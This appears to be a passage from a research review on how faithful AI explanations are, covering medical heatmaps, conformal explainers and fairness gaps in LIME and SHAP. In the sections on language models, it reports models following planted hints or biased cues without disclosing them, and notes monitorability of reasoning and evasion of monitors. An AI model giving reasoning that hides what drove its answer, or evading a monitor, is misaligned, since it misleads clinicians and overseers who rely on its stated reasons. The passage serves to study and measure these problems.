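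The comparison with random order changes far more. These heatmaps appear hardly better than chance when tested with black patches, but with attention masking the same Grad-CAM maps beat chance by 0.176. The black patches probably disrupt the network's predictions so badly that it hardly matters which ones go first. Attention masking is the better test here, and its results suggest that the best heatmaps identify patches the model relies on. Results from the insertion test support this, with 0.637 for Grad-CAM and 0.505 for a random order (higher is better).

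Looking at the maps would not have revealed these differences. In the malignant case shown in the paper, all the methods tied to a particular diagnosis, including HiResCAM, highlighted the lesion. Grad-CAM's map was more diffuse than the others.

Attention maps do not depend on the diagnosis, so comparing them directly with Grad-CAM may be unfair. Poolpol and colleagues therefore averaged each of the other methods' maps over the three diagnoses. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, making it worse than the 0.407 for the last layer's attention weights. The researchers suggest that part of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from targeting a specific diagnosis. But they also changed how Grad-CAM handles negative values when averaging, which could account for some of the difference. A radiologist who wants to know why the model predicted "malignant" still needs the map for that diagnosis.

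The model classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. A better model might rely on fewer patches, and the methods might then rank differently.

An earlier paper on this type of model, *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, reports that the transformer provides better explainability than an older 3D network. A radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from the older network. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to its core. These ratings measure plausibility. The comparison also changed both the network and the explanation method, so it cannot show which was responsible for the reported improvement.

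HiResCAM's poor result is surprising, because in theory it should describe small changes better than Grad-CAM. Let $A_{pj}$ be the value in cell $p$ of internal grid $j$, and let $G_{pj}$ be the slope of the model's score with respect to that value. For small changes,

$$\Delta y \approx \sum_{p,j} G_{pj}\,\Delta A_{pj}$$

Grad-CAM replaces all the slopes in a grid with their average. Suppose a grid has four cells, and the slope is 4 in the cell over a small tumour and 0 in the others. Grad-CAM uses 1 for all four, so it understates the tumour's effect and shows the background as having an effect when it has none. HiResCAM avoids both errors by keeping the separate slopes.

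Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM's worst-case error on this formula is at least as large as that of their own method, which calculates the best equally simple set of weights. Their method is still no more faithful than HiResCAM by this measure, because HiResCAM's error on the formula is zero. The proof also covers only small changes, whereas the breast MRI test removed whole patches, and a method that does well on one can do badly on the other.

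On brain MRI, their method beat HiResCAM by 71% on the hit rate, which again measures plausibility. Part of the gain came from combining coarse and fine grids. On everyday photographs, combining grids raised the hit rate by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects but by only 1 point for the largest. So heatmaps have trouble with small tumours partly because the tumours are small relative to the grid, and the same problem would occur with a small bird in a photograph.

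### The claim of 30 to 40% fidelity

Singh, Hathaway and colleagues (2025) state in *Beyond Post hoc Explanations* that LIME and SHAP achieve only 30 to 40% fidelity in medical imaging. They attribute this figure to their own meta-analysis of 67 studies in radiology, pathology and ophthalmology, but the results they report from it are 0.81 for LIME, 0.38 for SHAP and 0.54 for Grad-CAM. The 30 to 40% figure therefore fits SHAP but is less than half the result for LIME.

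Singh and colleagues define fidelity as the correlation between each region's importance score and the change in the model's output when someone covers that region. SHAP's correlation of 0.38 means that its scores account for about 14% of the variation in those changes, not that 38% of its explanations are right. The paper also says that explanations misrepresent the model in 55 to 68% of cases, but it doesn't show how to calculate this range from the correlations.

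The pooled numbers may themselves be unreliable. The review included studies that reported fidelity, stability or a comparison of model performance, so some of the 67 may not have measured fidelity. Yet the fidelity table gives only the full count of studies for each specialty, with no separate count for each method. Singh and colleagues credit their fidelity test to the 2018 paper *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, which is mainly about stability. They also found large differences between studies and little standardisation in how they measured fidelity, which makes an average hard to interpret.

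The reference list has 38 entries, so it cannot include all 67 studies, and the raw data are available only on request. A hospital should not use the 30 to 40% figure to judge a product and should be almost as wary of the 0.81 for LIME.

### Setting the fidelity level in advance

The tests so far measure the fidelity of a finished heatmap. The method in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) instead lets the user choose a fidelity level, such as 95%, and enlarges the highlighted region until it should meet that level. Fidelity here means that the model still predicts the same class when a fixed value replaces everything outside the highlighted region.

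1. Set aside $k$ images for calibration and make a heatmap for each.
2. For each image $i$, find the highest cut-off $\sigma_i$ at which the region above the cut-off is enough to keep the model's prediction.
3. For an allowed error rate $\epsilon$, choose the highest cut-off $\sigma_\epsilon$ that satisfies

$$\frac{|\{i:\sigma_i\ge\sigma_\epsilon\}|+1}{k+1}\ge 1-\epsilon$$

4. For a new image, show everything above $\sigma_\epsilon$.

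At a 95% level, at least 949 of the 999 calibration images must have a cut-off of $\sigma_\epsilon$ or higher. Alkhatib and Lowry prove that the chance of leaving out something needed to keep the prediction is then at most $\epsilon$. The proof assumes that the new image and the calibration images are independent draws from the same population. A new scanner or a different mix of patients would break this assumption, so the hospital would have to recalibrate.

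The guarantee also implies only that the highlighted region contains a smaller region that is enough to keep the prediction. The extra area can bring in evidence for another class and change the prediction, which may be why measured fidelity sometimes fell short. On photographs of pets, with a 95% level and a fast version of SHAP, the highlighted regions kept the prediction for 90.5% of 2,733 test images. That shortfall of 4.5 points is larger than the one or two points that chance would explain.

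A bad heatmap can meet the chosen level by highlighting nearly everything. At the 95% level, the fast version of SHAP had to highlight 24% of the image on one set of animal photographs, 57% on the pets and 95% on a set of flowers. KernelSHAP, a slower version, had to highlight about 95% on all three. A user who accepts less certainty gets a smaller region. On the animal photographs, the region grew to 49% of the image at the 99% level and shrank to 14% at 85%.

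Alkhatib and Lowry tested six sets of everyday images and no medical ones. Their datasets mostly avoid a problem that arises in screening programmes, where most scans are healthy. If the model also classifies a blank image as healthy, almost any region is enough to keep a healthy prediction. With lesions in 5% of scans, a 95% guarantee could hold even if the highlighted region failed for every patient with a lesion. A hospital could prevent this by calibrating separately on scans the model classifies as positive, but it would need several hundred of them to set a 95% level with any precision.

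## Testing what language models say about their own answers

LIME and Grad-CAM can both be wrong, but each works from the model's outputs or internal values. A language model's explanation of its own answer is just more text from the same model, with no such built-in link, and a false explanation can read as well as a true one.

A language model can explain its answer after giving it, or it can reason in writing first. Researchers call the second approach chain of thought. This reasoning can affect the answer because each word becomes part of the input for the next. Models trained to reason at length write a long trace and then a short response. The largest providers withhold the full trace, so a clinician or a loan applicant usually sees only the response. Researchers often treat the reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) counted 42 medical AI papers from one year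 that used chain of thought, and 16 of them presented it as a way to interpret the model.

### Planting a hint

The simplest test checks whether an explanation mentions something that is known to have influenced the answer.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B.
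3. If the model switches to B, check whether its explanation mentions the note.

A model sometimes switches to B by chance, so careful testers also measure how often it picks B with no hint.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues applied this approach to modern language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They steered models towards particular answers, and the models' explanations justified those answers without mentioning the steering. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example inspired by that work. When asked whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job, GPT-3.5 chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When only the sexes were swapped, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age and skills but never gender.

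Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the hint test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The rate at which models mentioned the hints they had used was often below 20%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports a better result for DeepSeek-R1, which described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model. Disclosure also varies with the type of hint, so a buyer can learn very little about a model from a single disclosure rate. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

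Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tried the test on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They told ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these runs, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

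Test results depend heavily on whether the tester reads a model's reasoning trace or its visible response. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one of two misleading sentences to each of 8,627 medical questions. One sentence gave fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option, and the other only asserted that the wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the fabricated evidence and 49% after the assertion, and two open models chose it more often in both cases. On a subset of 1,153 questions, 81% to 98% of reasoning traces mentioned the added sentence, but only 7% to 90% of visible responses did.

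Leaving the sentence out of an explanation is a problem only if the sentence changed the answer. Multiplying two of the study's figures gives the share of all responses that both left out the sentence and chose the wrong option.

| Model | Response omits false evidence | Omits it and picks the wrong option | Response omits bare assertion | Omits it and picks the wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
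| R1-14B | 10% | 1% | 73% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54% | 8% | 93% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 1% | 87% | 53% |

GPT-5.4 failed to mention the false evidence about half the time, but almost always because it had not followed that evidence. The bare assertion is far more worrying because it misled the model without being mentioned in more than half of all responses. Linzmayer and Elhadad also had another language model look for answers in which the first model had been misled. It caught 78% of them when it read an open model's trace with guidance on what to look for, and at most 32% when it read only responses, with 5% false alarms.

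*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the assumption behind these tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might make a model consider option B more carefully and find genuine medical reasons for it. An explanation that gave only those reasons would be incomplete but not false. A clinician would still want to know that the answer depended on a stray note in the record.

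Planted hints are also artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard questions that contain no hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time.

### Changing a fact in the question

A hint test covers only the influence the tester planted. Matton and colleagues instead compare everything an explanation cites with everything that affects the answer. A helper model lists the concepts in a question, such as a patient's vital signs, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The tested model then answers each version 50 times. The repeats are necessary because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, the same question can produce different answers and explanations across runs.

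For a question $x$ and the set $V$ of versions in which concept $C$ differs, the effect of the concept is

$$\text{effect}(C)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x'\in V} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid x')\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

where $P(Y\mid x)$ is how often the model gives each answer and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far those frequencies move. The mention rate is the share of explanations, over all versions, which imply that the concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effect and mention rate across the concepts in the question. It is near 1 if the explanations mostly cite what matters, and negative if they mostly cite what doesn't.

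One of the medical questions describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice. Her blood pressure and pulse are low. On arrival at hospital she is alert, insists that she is fat, and refuses further fluids and meals. The question asks for the best long-term treatment, and the options include cognitive behavioural therapy and in-patient psychiatric care. These are some of the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

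| Concept | Effect on the answer | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

Suppose a model splits its answers 90–10 between two options. An effect of 0.32 would move the split to about 60–40, and an effect of 0.07 to about 77–23. Across these three concepts, the correlation is almost −1. Across all the concepts in the question, Matton and colleagues estimate −0.27, with a 90% interval from −0.75 to 0.22, so the score is very uncertain. The table is more useful because it shows that a clinician who checked Claude's stated reasons would look at the vital signs and the refusal, but would not learn that the patient's mental status had the largest effect.

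The study compared 30 medical questions with 30 questions designed to reveal social bias. The brackets give 90% intervals.

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

All three models scored lower on the medical questions, but this is weak evidence that medicine itself is the cause. The intervals overlap a lot, and the test only removed facts from the medical questions, while it both removed and swapped facts in the others. Medical cases also tend to contain several findings that point to the same diagnosis, so removing one may not change the answer. An explanation that cites that finding would then score badly even if the model had used it. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method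 can fail when concepts are correlated.

The model with the highest score isn't necessarily the safest either. GPT-3.5's explanations more often hid social bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid that mentioning two people's identities made the model decline to choose between them, an apparent effect of safety training.

It is also unclear whether older or smaller models explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own prediction would change. The edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. Studies may have reached different results because they used different measures. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, had already found that faithfulness depends on the type of explanation, the model and the task.

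### Removing or altering written steps

If a model's written reasoning produces its answer, damaging the reasoning should often change the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it and paraphrasing it.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran similar tests with 14 models on four sets of medical questions. Deleting, reordering or altering steps in the written reasoning left the typical model's accuracy unchanged. Nine open models were also about as accurate, at the median, when they answered without written reasoning.

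Xu and colleagues then edited the questions. After they changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute illness and recommended the same drug. After 72.9% of such edits across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the model gave the same answer and did not mention the new detail.

That figure is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it looks, because keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of edited questions and found that answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. If a model ignores a change in the patient's age and its reasoning doesn't mention age, that would count in the model's favour on Matton and colleagues' test. The mountain-sickness case is worse because the reasoning describes a patient who is no longer in the question. Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't drive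 the answer, and note that decorative reasoning doesn't necessarily misdescribe what drove the answer.

Afolabi and colleagues instead tested steps by having each model quote the words in the question that supported each one, then blacking out one quotation at a time and asking again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. But other text in the question may carry the same information, so the test cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one (*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, 2026).

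Afolabi and colleagues also state, incorrectly, that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them. In their results, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points for each model. The mistake comes from comparing a rate among right answers with a rate among wrong ones. ChatGPT started with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones. The reported figures imply that removals made about 5% of the right answers wrong (roughly five questions) and about 33% of the wrong answers right (roughly three).

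Written steps seem to matter more when a question is hard for the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took solutions that had led to a correct answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer.

| Questions | Gemma's accuracy before the change | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
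|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Exams in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Among the exam subjects, Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for general facts about the world, although every question had the same four-option format. Jia and Mu attribute this spread to how hard each subject is for the model, though from those two subjects alone it could look like an effect of domain on fidelity. They credit difficulty with 98.8% of the variation that their statistical analysis explains. But their measure of difficulty is just a ranking of four groups of questions, so that share includes the effects of anything else that differs between the groups.

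The kind of alteration could also matter a great deal. On hard arithmetic, changing a number led Gemma to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while inserting a false statement did so only 18.6%. The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason, followed altered steps much less often and did not show the same steady rise.

These are small models, but there is similar evidence from larger ones. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from the models' internal activity. On easy recall questions, they could do this long before the written reasoning revealed the answer. Stopping the models early cut the text they generated by up to 80% on general exam questions and by up to 30% on hard science questions, with similar accuracy.

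### When the model has to write its reasoning down

Several researchers reply that the hint tests are too pessimistic because the hints are too easy. A model can use "the answer is B" without writing anything down, but if a hint takes several steps to use, the model has to write those steps out. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and supported it with tests on Gemini models.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) provides the largest test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics problems they could not solve unaided, along with clues that led to the answer, so a model that got the right answer must have used the clue. Some clues took work to decode, such as a sum hidden in a note about a software update. In 21,272 runs with clues the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only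 three in which a model may have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue.

This is a looser standard than the earlier tests used. When METR counted only explicit mentions of the clue, the models were unreliable even with difficult clues. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to stop the models from ignoring the clues.

METR then had another model judge from the reasoning alone whether a clue had been used. It caught 99.3% of cases, wrongly flagged 3.8% of runs without a clue, and did almost as well on clues that needed no written reasoning. It may have done so well partly because the subject was mathematics. A correct answer to a very hard mathematics problem looks suspicious without a proper solution, whereas a model can write a short, plausible case for many wrong diagnoses.

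Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated Emmons's test on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer correctly, and added hints pointing to wrong answers. With simple hints, the models followed a hint without mentioning it 3 to 38 percentage points more often than chance would explain, and GPT-5.5 did this most often. With hints that required calculation, the excess fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and was close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these harder hints but almost always mentioned them.

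Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that the drop may also occur because a model fails to decode a hard hint, or is less willing to follow it after reasoning about it. The difficulty of a hint also varies between models. When hints required multiplying large numbers, written reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy in decoding them by 44 to 56 points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. A hospital or lender therefore could not assume that a result for one model applies to its replacement.

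The reply helps least with simple influences that a model can act on without written reasoning, such as an applicant's neighbourhood or a mistaken diagnosis copied into a patient's notes. However, Dhoot and colleagues found that models often wrote about hints they could have used silently, though they suspect this habit could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor that reads their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to contain incriminating information, but this evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

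## Whether fidelity depends on the domain, and whether one remedy works everywhere

It is unclear whether explanations are less faithful in medicine than in other domains. Language models' explanations scored lower on medical questions than on social ones, and heatmaps do badly on small tumours. But most studies use only one or two datasets per domain, and each dataset comes with its own groups, features, outcomes and models, any of which could produce the difference.

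### Law school and intensive care

In the audit by Balagopalan and colleagues, LIME's agreement with a neural network differed by an average of 12.2 percentage points between racial groups in the law school data, but by only 1.4 points between the sexes in the intensive-care data. The datasets differ in at least three ways besides domain, so the contrast may not be due to a difference between education and medicine.

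The law school data have five groups and the intensive-care data have two. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that this could be why the law school gaps were generally the largest. Having more groups usually makes each one smaller, which makes its fidelity score noisier. If an explanation's true fidelity is 90%, the typical chance error is about 5 points for a group of 40 people and 1 point for a group of 1,000. The law school data also have fewer features than the intensive-care data, 8 compared with 49.

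The third difference is how the researchers trained the networks. Because 95% of the law students passed the bar exam, the researchers duplicated the records of those who failed until both outcomes were equally common. They did not do this for intensive care, where 88% of patients survived. An appendix gives results for law school models trained without the duplicates. The table shows the mean difference between pairs of groups, in percentage points, for explanations of the neural networks.

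| Data | LIME, accuracy | Additive model, accuracy | Tree, accuracy | Tree, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, outcomes balanced | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Law school, outcomes not balanced | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Intensive care | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Whether the training data includes the duplicates accounts for most of the difference in accuracy gaps between the two datasets. It also changes the tree's AUROC gap almost fourfold, in the opposite direction. Without the duplicates, law school models tend to predict that over 99% of students will pass, and AUROC is unstable when a model predicts so few failures.

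Which domain looks worst also depends on whether one measures the gap in fidelity between groups or the overall shortfall from perfect fidelity. When decision trees imitated the neural networks, their AUROC was 73% for intensive care, 91% for law school, 96% for income and 99% for reoffending. Intensive care had the largest shortfall but one of the smaller gaps between groups. A shallow tree can use only some of the 49 intensive-care features, whereas the reoffending data have 6.

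The audit's results allow a rough breakdown of the variation in fidelity. They cover four datasets, two black-box models and three explanation methods, excluding SHAP because its scores are perfect by construction.

| Source of variation | Share of variation in overall fidelity (AUROC) | Share of variation in group gaps (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 50% | 22% |
| Black box | 6% | 20% |
| Explanation method | 13% | 10% |
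| Particular combinations of these | 31% | 49% |

These shares come from only 24 results, so they could change a lot with other datasets or methods. The dataset's share also includes everything that differs between the datasets, so the share due to domain could be much smaller. For group gaps, the combination matters most. LIME's gap was 20.6 points on the income network but only 2.4 points on the logistic regression trained on the same people.

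### Larger benchmarks

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, ran 17 heatmap methods on nine datasets and scored them on 20 measures of fidelity, stability and complexity. Three of the datasets consist of flat images of very different subjects: everyday photographs, retinal scans and aerial views. The methods' rankings changed little between datasets of the same type, including these three.

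The rankings changed much more with the type of data. LIME's median fidelity rank was 16th of 17 on flat images, 9th of 17 on 3D medical scans, and 6th of 14 on point clouds, which describe a shape by the positions of points on its surface. Grad-CAM and similar methods did worse on 3D scans than on flat images, which Klein and colleagues attribute partly to coarser maps. A hospital that moves from X-rays to CT scans stays in the same domain but may need a different explanation method.

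This is good evidence that the form of the data matters more than its subject when choosing a method. It is weaker evidence about fidelity itself, because a method could rank eighth on both photographs and retinal scans and still be much less faithful on one of them. The fidelity measures also disagreed with each other. For four of the methods, their agreement was significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases.

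In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, a version of SHAP and feature ablation on 32 tabular datasets with three kinds of model. Feature ablation replaces each feature with its average and records how much the output changes. One fidelity measure was the correlation between the features' scores and the changes in the output when the researchers altered those features.

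The researchers sorted the results into ten bands by how well the models predicted. For cases that all three models got right, the mean correlation across the bands ranged from −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME, 0.28 to 0.57 for SHAP and 0.81 to 0.94 for feature ablation. The method therefore mattered more than the models' accuracy, although feature ablation scores well almost automatically because it works much like the measure. Within one band, LIME's correlations ranged from −0.34 to 0.98.

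In a deletion test on the same explanations, the three methods' means were within about 0.04 of one another in every band, while the bands ranged from 0.28 to 0.64. A lender who read only this test would think the choice of method hardly mattered, although the first test made it look decisive.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the dataset affects explanations more than the model's accuracy does. But the number of features had only a weak to moderate correlation with fidelity. They gave LIME and SHAP 200 altered copies per case, whether the dataset had 4 features or 1,776. That is plenty for 4 features, which can be present or absent in only 16 combinations, but with 1,776 features there are far fewer copies than scores to estimate. Some of the apparent effect of complexity could therefore come from the fixed number of copies, which a tester could check by using more.

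Even within one type of data, the same change of model can have opposite effects on how an explanation method ranks for fidelity. *DeepFaith* (2025) ranks explanation methods by their average position on ten fidelity measures. Replacing an LSTM, an older kind of text network, with a transformer improved feature ablation's average rank from 6.4 to 5.1 on one text dataset and worsened it from 6.6 to 8.5 on another.

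Few studies formally measure how much each factor contributes to the variation in scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) does so for written descriptions of the features inside language models, which are not explanations of single outputs. The choice of text corpus accounted for 23% to 60% of the variation, and the choice of explainer for 5% to 11%. Doing the same for medicine and lending would require several datasets from each domain, with similar numbers of features and groups, and the same models, methods and measures. None of the studies above has this design, so they cannot show that fidelity depends on the domain itself, but they do show that an audit of one hospital's model is a poor guide to another's.

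### Causes of gaps between groups

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that a gap between groups can come from the model or from the assumptions of the explanation method. Unequal group sizes cannot explain every such gap, since Dhaini and colleagues found gaps on sets of paired sentences with 1,610 about each sex.

Another possible cause is that other features reveal a person's group. None of the models in the audit received people's sex or race, but Balagopalan and colleagues could predict the group better than chance from the remaining features in all four datasets. If the features $X$ had the same distribution in every group $G$, any gap would be due to chance, because agreement between the explanation $g$ and the model $f$ depends only on the features:

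$$X \perp G \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr[g(X)=f(X)\mid G=j]\ \text{is the same for every group } j$$

Recoverable group information makes a gap possible but does not guarantee one. Race could also be recovered from the features in the reoffending data, where the gaps were small.

To test this cause, Balagopalan and colleagues kept only ten intensive-care features that individually carried no information about sex. The accuracy gaps for the additive model and the tree fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, but the tree's AUROC gap still reached 6.6 points. The new black boxes predicted death for only about 3% of patients, which makes labels easy to match, but correcting the imbalance gave similar results. Cutting the features from 49 to 10 also simplifies the surrogates' task, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of group information. Removing 39 features at random, and repeating this ten times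 with different sets, would provide a comparison.

Balagopalan and colleagues also noticed that fidelity gaps were largest for the income and law school models, which they describe as the least fair. That is true if fairness means equal accuracy, since those two neural networks were 11 to 12 points more accurate for some groups than for others, compared with about 2 points for the other two networks. But the reoffending network was the least fair by demographic parity, with a 22-point difference in average predictions between groups, and it had some of the smallest fidelity gaps.

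Mhasawade and colleagues tested four other causes by simulating 20,000 people in two groups and explaining the resulting models with LIME. The table gives the largest fidelity gap they found for a neural network under each condition.

| What the researchers varied | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|
| How differently a feature affects the outcome in each group (concept shift) | 27.6 points |
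| How much of one group's range is missing from the training data (covariate shift) | 4.5 points |
| One group's share of the training data | 1.6 points |
| The effect of a feature that the model never receives | 1.6 points |

In the strongest concept shift, raising one feature made the outcome more likely in one group and less likely in the other, as if extra working hours raised men's chance of a high income and lowered women's. The 27.6-point gap occurred when the network did not receive the group label, and the gap was 5.9 points when it did. The feature's values differed between the groups, so a network without the label could use them to infer the group. Its output would then bend sharply where the groups meet, and a straight-line explanation could fit one group much worse than the other. Logistic regression could not learn this pattern, and its gap stayed below 0.6 points.

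The order of the causes in the table depends on how strong the researchers made each one. A different simulation could reverse it.

The results on real data only partly matched the simulation. In the income data, where working hours relate to income differently for men and women, giving the network people's sex widened the gap from 6.7 to 7.8 points instead of narrowing it. Leaving out nationality narrowed the gap from 8.3 to 7.0 points, whereas leaving out a relevant feature had widened it in the simulation. Mhasawade and colleagues nonetheless call the findings on these two causes consistent in their abstract. They suggest that the income data have more complicated relationships, and note that no benchmark datasets exist for studying these gaps.

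### Changing the explanation

Balagopalan and colleagues retrained LIME with Just Train Twice, a technique that focuses on the examples a model gets wrong. It suits LIME because it doesn't require group labels, which LIME's altered copies of a person don't have.

1. Fit LIME's usual linear model to the altered copies.
2. Find the copies that it puts on the wrong side of the 50% cut-off. Call this set $E$.
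3. Multiply the weights of those copies by a number $\lambda$ greater than 1.
4. Fit the linear model again.

The second fit minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{z\in E}\pi_x(z)\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\sum_{z\notin E}\pi_x(z)\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2$$

where $\pi_x(z)$ is the usual weight for closeness to the person. The retraining narrowed the AUROC gaps for the neural networks on income, law school and intensive care, with no significant loss of overall fidelity. On income, the only dataset where the study reports a significant improvement, it used a lenient 10% threshold, and a gap of 1 to 2 points remained.

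Retraining did not reduce the gap for reoffending, but that gap was only 0.7 points beforehand, so this is weak evidence that the technique fails in criminal justice.

For the decision trees, the researchers duplicated people from smaller groups until every group was the same size. This did not significantly reduce the gaps overall. It looked promising for the intensive-care neural network but substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression on the same patients. Duplication gives a group more weight when the tree is fitted, but it adds no new information about that group, and a shallow tree has few branches to divide among the groups.

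Including more features in an explanation often narrowed the gaps for LIME and SHAP, but longer explanations are harder for readers to follow. Koriche and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can handle only about four or five interacting variables at once, while a complete intensive-care explanation has 49.

Switching explanation methods sometimes helped more than retraining. Replacing LIME with an additive surrogate removed most of the accuracy gap on the income network but slightly widened the gap on intensive care. As with the credit tools, no method was best in every case. The additive surrogate is also a global explanation, so a lender who switches to it would have to derive each applicant's reasons from curves fitted to everyone.

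Koriche and colleagues also developed a faster alternative to the exact method described earlier. It repeatedly improves the fit, keeps only the allowed number of features and restores the match with the model's output at the explained case. Its relevance error was lower than LIME's across different explanation lengths, neighbourhoods and sample sizes, and rarely differed from the exact method's by more than a few hundredths. The researchers did not compare groups, so the method's effect on gaps between groups is unknown.

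Balagopalan and colleagues varied how far LIME's altered copies lie from the person. With very distant copies, fidelity was close to 100% and the gaps were small, because the nearest copies dominated the fit and LIME reproduced the output for the person almost exactly. The audit checks only that output, so the explanation would pass even if it were useless for predicting what happens when the applicant's debt changes.

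How a developer encodes numbers can also change an explanation without changing its fidelity score. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), different encodings of the income data changed LIME's feature scores while its local R-squared stayed almost constant. A developer would therefore have no basis for choosing between these encodings by R-squared alone.

### Changing the black box

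Balagopalan and colleagues also tried to fix the model instead of the explanation, by giving each group equal weight in the black box's training data. The results were mixed. For the neural networks, LIME's accuracy gap fell from 12.2 to 6.7 points on the law school data and barely changed on the income data (20.6 to 19.1), but rose from 2.4 to 4.6 on the reoffending data. Even the law school result was not a clear improvement, because the AUROC gap rose from 6.6 to 8.6 points and overall AUROC fell from 93.5% to 88.9%.

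They then trained fairer neural networks for law school and intensive care. During training, a second network tried to guess each person's group from the main network's predictions and the true outcomes, and the main network learned to make this difficult. The paper reports that the law school tree's accuracy gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the fairer network was trained without duplicated records of failing students, so the 0.8-point gap should be compared with the 3.9-point gap for the ordinary network trained without them. On intensive care, the tree's accuracy gap fell from 2.0 to 1.6 points, while its AUROC gap rose from 3.0 to 4.1, a change small enough to be noise.

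The effect of fairness on predictive performance is also hard to judge. The law school network's AUROC for predicting who passes fell from 82.9% to 62.4%, but part of this could again be due to the missing duplicates. When the researchers pushed for almost equal predictions across races, the network predicted that over 99% of students would pass. Ordinary networks trained without duplicates do much the same, so the push for fairness may not be the cause. In intensive care, the fairer network predicted deaths slightly better, with an AUROC of 81.3% against 78.4%.

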